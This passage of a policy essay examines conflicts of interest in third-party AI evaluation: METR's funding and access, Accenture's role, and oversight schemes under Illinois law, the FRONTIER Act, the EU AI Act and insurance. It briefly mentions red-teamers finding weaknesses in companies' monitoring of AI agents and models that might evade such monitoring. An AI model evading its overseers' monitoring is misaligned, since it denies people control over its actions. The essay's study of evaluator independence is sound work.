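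Gyges then traces METR's funding. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Open Philanthropy funded. Open Philanthropy's main funders have invested in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR no longer gets money directly from Open Philanthropy, but it received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Open Philanthropy had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits that this is impossible to prove.

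The chain resembles the way money from Philip Morris International reached researchers through several organisations. But Philip Morris International created its foundation and was its only funder, while Anthropic did not create METR and was not its only funder. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. If the RAND grant was part of that total, it made up about a seventh. Losing the grant would hurt METR but probably wouldn't force it to close.

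Free tokens tie METR to the companies more directly. METR needs large amounts of AI use for its research, and Gyges points out that the tokens would cost METR millions of dollars to buy. They bias an evaluator less than a fee would, because nobody at METR can spend them on anything else, but they still make METR depend on the companies' goodwill.

### The threat of losing access

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that a supervisor has the power of the state, while METR has only the authority Anthropic gives it and could take away. METR told the press it had about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands. Gyges concludes that METR could not even record what Anthropic is doing, let alone restrain it.

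The objection about authority is right, however honest METR is. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor after a bad report. METR's main protection is that Anthropic would look terrible if it ended access soon after an unfavourable finding. That protection is weaker against less visible penalties, such as slower answers to questions or a narrower scope next time.

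METR relies heavily on developers' cooperation. It lists 15 reports on the abilities of AI models, and it produced 12 of them, including every report on an OpenAI or Anthropic model, in partnership with the developers. The other three concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models anyone can download. METR says it also sometimes evaluates models after release without their developers' involvement, but an outsider can't evaluate an unreleased model that way.

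Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 can't prevent the prospect of future access from influencing a current evaluation. Even if the company makes no threat, an evaluator can see that a harsh report might end its access. Disclosing this conflict doesn't help much, since every embedded evaluator has it.

A small team can discover a lot if it chooses a narrow question and gets the right documents, so the complaint about staff numbers is less convincing. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, also in three weeks, with similar results. But a small team has to rely on the company to point out where else to look.

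Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its findings on Anthropic's speed. With those findings, METR corrected the impression left by the public Risk Report and so answered the charge that it would merely repeat what Anthropic said. The charge that Anthropic could stop METR from making another such correction is not answered by the findings.

### Accenture as evaluator

The consulting company Accenture agreed to work inside Anthropic as an evaluator on 18 September, the day the AI Evaluator Forum published its letter. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes assessing the models' alignment and trying to break their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over the next five years.

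That is a lot of money for evaluation, and it would help with the shortage of staff. Accenture is also far larger than METR and does not depend on donations from AI investors, so losing Anthropic's goodwill would not threaten its survival.

Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI. Anthropic presents this as an advantage, because Accenture knows how organisations use AI in practice. But this work also gives Accenture an interest in customers believing that AI models are safe enough to buy. A report that discouraged customers from using Claude could reduce demand for Accenture's consulting, even if Anthropic never paid Accenture for an evaluation.

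Rules modelled on financial auditing might not prevent this, because they restrict only what auditors sell to the companies they audit. Accenture's consulting clients are mainly businesses that use AI, so a similar rule would not address much of its conflict of interest. In its letter, the Forum goes further and asks that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture and Anthropic could show that they meet that condition by publishing their contracts with each other and how much each earns from them.

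Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. This rule is useful, but it addresses an investor's conflict of interest. Accenture's conflict is closer to a distributor's, because its sales depend on demand for the product it tests.

### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

Developers sometimes change their work after outside criticism. OpenAI changed its tests of gpt-oss, and Anthropic planned to correct its February Risk Report after METR's review, though the review came too late to affect the release.

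Evaluators and developers could make the effects of such reviews easier to judge by publishing a list of recommendations with each report, then recording which ones the company accepted or rejected and whether any delayed a release.

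## Laws and proposals for independent checks

Anthropic and OpenAI decide how much access their embedded evaluators get. A law could take that decision away from them, but the American laws passed so far mostly leave it to the companies.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, rely on what developers publish about themselves. Illinois will also require an annual outside audit. The European Union has a regulator with stronger powers. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire government-licensed verifiers. Other proposals would create an industry self-regulator or make developers buy liability insurance.

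| Scheme | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who sees the evidence | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Company, if it uses one | Company | Whoever the company shows it to | Company |
| Illinois SB 315 | Company | Company | Auditor, while the state gets a redacted report | Company |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Company, but the European Commission can appoint its own experts | Company, for evaluators it appoints | Evaluators and the Commission | Company at first, but the Commission can have a model withdrawn |
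| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Company, from licensed verifiers | Company | Verifier and Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary, if catastrophe is imminent |
| White House Accord, as OpenAI applies it | Company | Varies | Evaluators, within limits the company sets | Company |
| Industry standards body (proposal) | The body | Developers jointly | Undecided | Company at first, perhaps the body later |
| Compulsory insurance (proposal) | Insurer | Developer, through premiums | Insurer | Insurer, if release requires cover |

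### Laws that enforce a company's own promises

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. According to DLA Piper (2026), it is very similar to the California and New York laws apart from the audits. All three require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that they write themselves.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires a framework that describes how the company sets its danger thresholds, applies safeguards and decides whether to release a model. The Act doesn't specify what those danger thresholds should be.

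California and New York require a developer to describe how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* points out that the developer is describing its own policy and is not required to have an audit. A developer could comply by promising very little outside testing and doing only what it promised.

Holding a company to its own promises is still useful. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an Illinois auditor would have had to state whether OpenAI had "substantially complied" with its promises and describe any important deviation, though perhaps not until months after the release.

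A developer can change the promises in its framework. The Illinois Act gives it 30 days after an important change to publish the new framework and a justification. That rule would have allowed Anthropic to drop its commitment to pause, since it published both the new policy and its reasons. Companies that must keep their promises also have a reason to promise less, which may be why Anthropic wrote a less detailed framework for California.

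### The independence rule in Illinois

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. It can't hire an auditor if either of them "has a financial interest in the other party". It may pay the auditor, but "shall not condition any payment or the amount of any payment on the results".

This wording clearly excludes an auditor that owns shares in the developer. Because the Act doesn't define "financial interest", it is less clear whether the wording excludes a consulting firm whose sales depend on the developer's products, as Accenture's do. The wording also doesn't expressly cover donations from the developer's employees. The audit report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it, which should include discussions about jobs of the kind that AEF-1's checklist missed.

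The larger weakness is that the developer chooses the auditor and could replace a strict one the following year. Banning payment by results won't remove the pressure on auditors to be lenient, since even the flat-fee agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments favoured their clients.

The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, although the developer can forbid copying and require the auditor to read the material on its premises. The developer sends Illinois only a redacted report, with material removed for reasons such as trade secrets and security, and the same redactions apply if the state asks for the report. Illinois officials would therefore see little more of an audit than the public does, whereas the FDA gets drug companies' full trial results.

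Employees may fill some of the gaps. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law requires large developers to set up an anonymous reporting process, send monthly updates to employees who use it, and brief directors every quarter. New York's law has no whistleblower protection.

The financial penalties in Illinois's AI safety law are small for the companies it covers. *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* (da Costa) puts them at $3 million, or 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest developer covered.

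### What the European Union adds

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the California and New York laws because all depend largely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that the code specifies when a developer needs an independent assessment. The code makes exceptions, including for a developer that searches properly but can't find a qualified evaluator.

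The EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. No American state has taken such powers. However, developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so a dangerous one may already be in use by the time the Commission orders its withdrawal.

### Regulatory markets and the FRONTIER Act

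Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, wants governments to license private regulators. Under her plan for "regulatory markets", the government would set the required level of safety, and developers would have to buy oversight from one of several competing regulators. A regulator that failed to meet the government's standards could lose its licence. Hadfield argues that legislators understand AI less well than the companies do and can't rewrite detailed rules fast enough, while competing specialists could keep improving their methods.

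Other laws and proposals make independent checks voluntary. California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an approved private body, but the bill failed. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five licensed verifiers. Their certificates will help a company in court but will not fully protect it. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such laws, calls these bodies independent verification organisations.

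The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make verification compulsory for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Somewhat smaller developers would need only an annual compliance audit, under almost the same independence rule as in Illinois. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan sponsored the bill, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists as pending in a House committee.

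A verifier would judge whether the developer's framework was good enough and whether the developer followed it. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks. Verifiers would report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to describe any limits on their access. Officials could read the unredacted report and review whether the public version left out too much. They could also order another assessment to reproduce the findings, much like the back-checks in Gujarat.

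A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. If the verifier found inadequate safeguards but no imminent danger, it could recommend changes but could not delay the release.

The bill's safety standard is also hard to apply. Risk reduction is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. In simplified form:

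expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × size of catastrophe

Suppose a model is expected to bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the model passes. If the chance is 3%, the expected damage is $300 billion and the model fails. Nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to tell 1% from 3%, and a verifier that wanted to keep its client could sincerely come to believe the lower figure.

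### The objection to hiring your own referee

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that the developer would usually choose and pay its verifier under these schemes. Verifiers would then have a reason to compete by being lenient.

The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this through licensing. A verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and report where its money comes from. It could lose its licence if a model it verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned about the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But a verifier could approve weak safeguards for years before anything went wrong. The bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. An injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

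I think the objection to the bill as written is sound. Congress could address it by having the Commerce Department collect the fees and assign verifiers at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat. That would weaken the competition for customers that Hadfield's plan depends on, but verifiers could still compete on accuracy if the department gave more work to those whose findings were confirmed when someone repeated the assessment.

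### Would compulsory insurance work better?

The Institute for Law & AI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own money, so it would have a reason to hire rigorous evaluators and charge careless developers more. If developers couldn't release a model without insurance, an insurer could also block the release by refusing to cover it.

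Insurers can sometimes gain from safety benefits that their customers ignore. In another article, the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects its neighbours. The owner has little reason to pay for protecting them, but a company that insures the whole street has a reason to do so. The article's author discloses working for an AI insurance start-up, so there is a commercial interest behind this remedy too.

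The difficulty is that an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit. If *p* is the yearly probability of a disaster, *D* the damage and *L* the limit, then:

insurer's expected yearly loss = *p* × (the smaller of *D* and *L*)

A hypothetical disaster that would cost $100 billion and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year causes $100 million in expected damage a year. An insurer with a $1 billion policy would expect to lose $1 million of that. A safeguard that halved the risk for $10 million a year would prevent $50 million in expected damage but save the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer would have no financial reason to demand it. Insurance should therefore work better for frequent, moderate losses than for the catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

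Experience with cyber insurance is not encouraging either. The Institute for Law & AI acknowledges elsewhere that companies often kept attacks secret, so insurers didn't know how common or costly they were. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* estimates that the market took about 20 years to mature, and argues that insurers learned to price risk but not to verify customers' precautions. Insurers of businesses that use AI have the same problem, because they often can't tell which models a customer runs or whether its controls exist.

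The insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

A government scheme would not need willing insurers. Trout (2024) proposed that a public agency charge developers a compulsory fee for each large training run, with independent experts helping to model the risk. Trout recommended basing the fee on effective computing power, which is the amount of computing that goes into a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. This is fairly easy to calculate, but if the fee depended on it alone, a careful developer would pay as much as a reckless one with a model of the same size.

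Insurance would have the advantage of changing who employs the evaluator. It would still require evaluators, and insurers would probably need mandatory incident reports and outside assessments before they could set sensible prices. Insurance looks more useful as an addition to licensed verification than as a replacement for it.

### The White House Accord and an industry self-regulator

OpenAI counts its embedded evaluators as fulfilling its White House Accord pledge to work with independent outsiders, even though it chose them and set the limits of their access.

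The administration has preferred to let the industry police itself. One official told Curi that the leading companies needed to agree on what they wanted, and that they had "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models" if they thought the situation was so dire. This approach does not address the competition problem Anthropic cited when it dropped its commitment to pause.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed a more formal arrangement modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator for American brokerage firms. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a body funded by developers and overseen by the federal government. Its reviews before release would be voluntary at first but could later become a condition of selling a model.

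By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that such a regulator's success would depend on design choices then being made.

Joint funding would prevent any single developer from punishing a tester by withholding its fee. But developers also share interests, as the cigarette companies did when they jointly funded their research council. An AI standards body's independence would depend partly on who appointed its board, who wrote its tests, and whether the government could overrule them.

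### Which developers supported which rules

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has gone further than Hassabis, calling for a federal agency like the FAA that could block releases from its first day. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53 before California passed it. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to models and markets to make them comply.

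OpenAI backed the Illinois law, which an industry trade group opposed. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told WIRED in *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* that the company's policy now centred on passing a series of similar state laws. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that industry lobbyists had also urged lawmakers to create a national standard through such state laws. OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act, according to a Politico report cited by Rubio-Licht.

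Those positions make commercial sense together, because one set of rules costs less to follow than fifty. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which would probably end the Illinois audits. It would also become the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. OpenAI would therefore accept closer federal inspection but gain protection from other rules.

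A company's commercial advantage from the bill doesn't make the bill bad, just as DuPont's advantage from the CFC treaty didn't make the treaty bad. Private lobbying may reveal more than public endorsements. Industry had complained about the auditing and data-sharing requirements in an earlier federal draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. If developers published the amendments they asked for, voters could see whether a company that endorsed independent audits had also tried to weaken them.

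### Are there enough independent evaluators?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, says that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, reply that much of the expertise already exists at METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, cybersecurity companies and large audit firms. They say that no system requires and rewards the work. Both sides have a stake, since the Forum's members would have to undergo the assessments and Andrew Freedman runs Fathom.

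The number of organisations able to carry out independent checks depends on the type of check. The Forum distinguishes between confirming a developer's work and testing a model with the assessor's own methods. A compliance audit mostly involves the first, and Illinois lets a firm qualify by employing or contracting with technical experts. Many large audit firms could qualify this way by 2028, but far fewer organisations could judge whether a new model might evade its developer's monitoring.

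The shortage of verifiers is a good reason to start with the largest developers, as the FRONTIER Act does. But the bill doesn't require verification until a year after the government licenses the first verifier with room for a client. If nobody qualifies, the requirement never takes effect. A firm deadline, with government testers as a fallback, would prevent the shortage from exempting developers permanently.

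A strict independence rule could make the shortage worse. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials answer such complaints by pointing out that the research community has always been small, and that former employees of developers are well suited to judging those developers' models.

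That explains why these ties are common, but it is no reason to ignore them. A regulator could make people with close ties step aside. It could also assign a second evaluator from outside their circle, perhaps a defence contractor such as Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI for clients. Booz Allen has its own commercial interests, but they differ from METR's.

Shared donors need a different remedy, because an evaluator can't easily replace a large part of its income. The FRONTIER Act would make verifiers disclose their funding, which is useful but wouldn't make them less dependent on it. A compulsory levy on developers would give evaluators an alternative to donations from people who own shares in the industry. No funding rule can change the fact that evaluators might still share a worldview with the researchers they assess. This is another reason to publish the evidence, as Cotra recommends.
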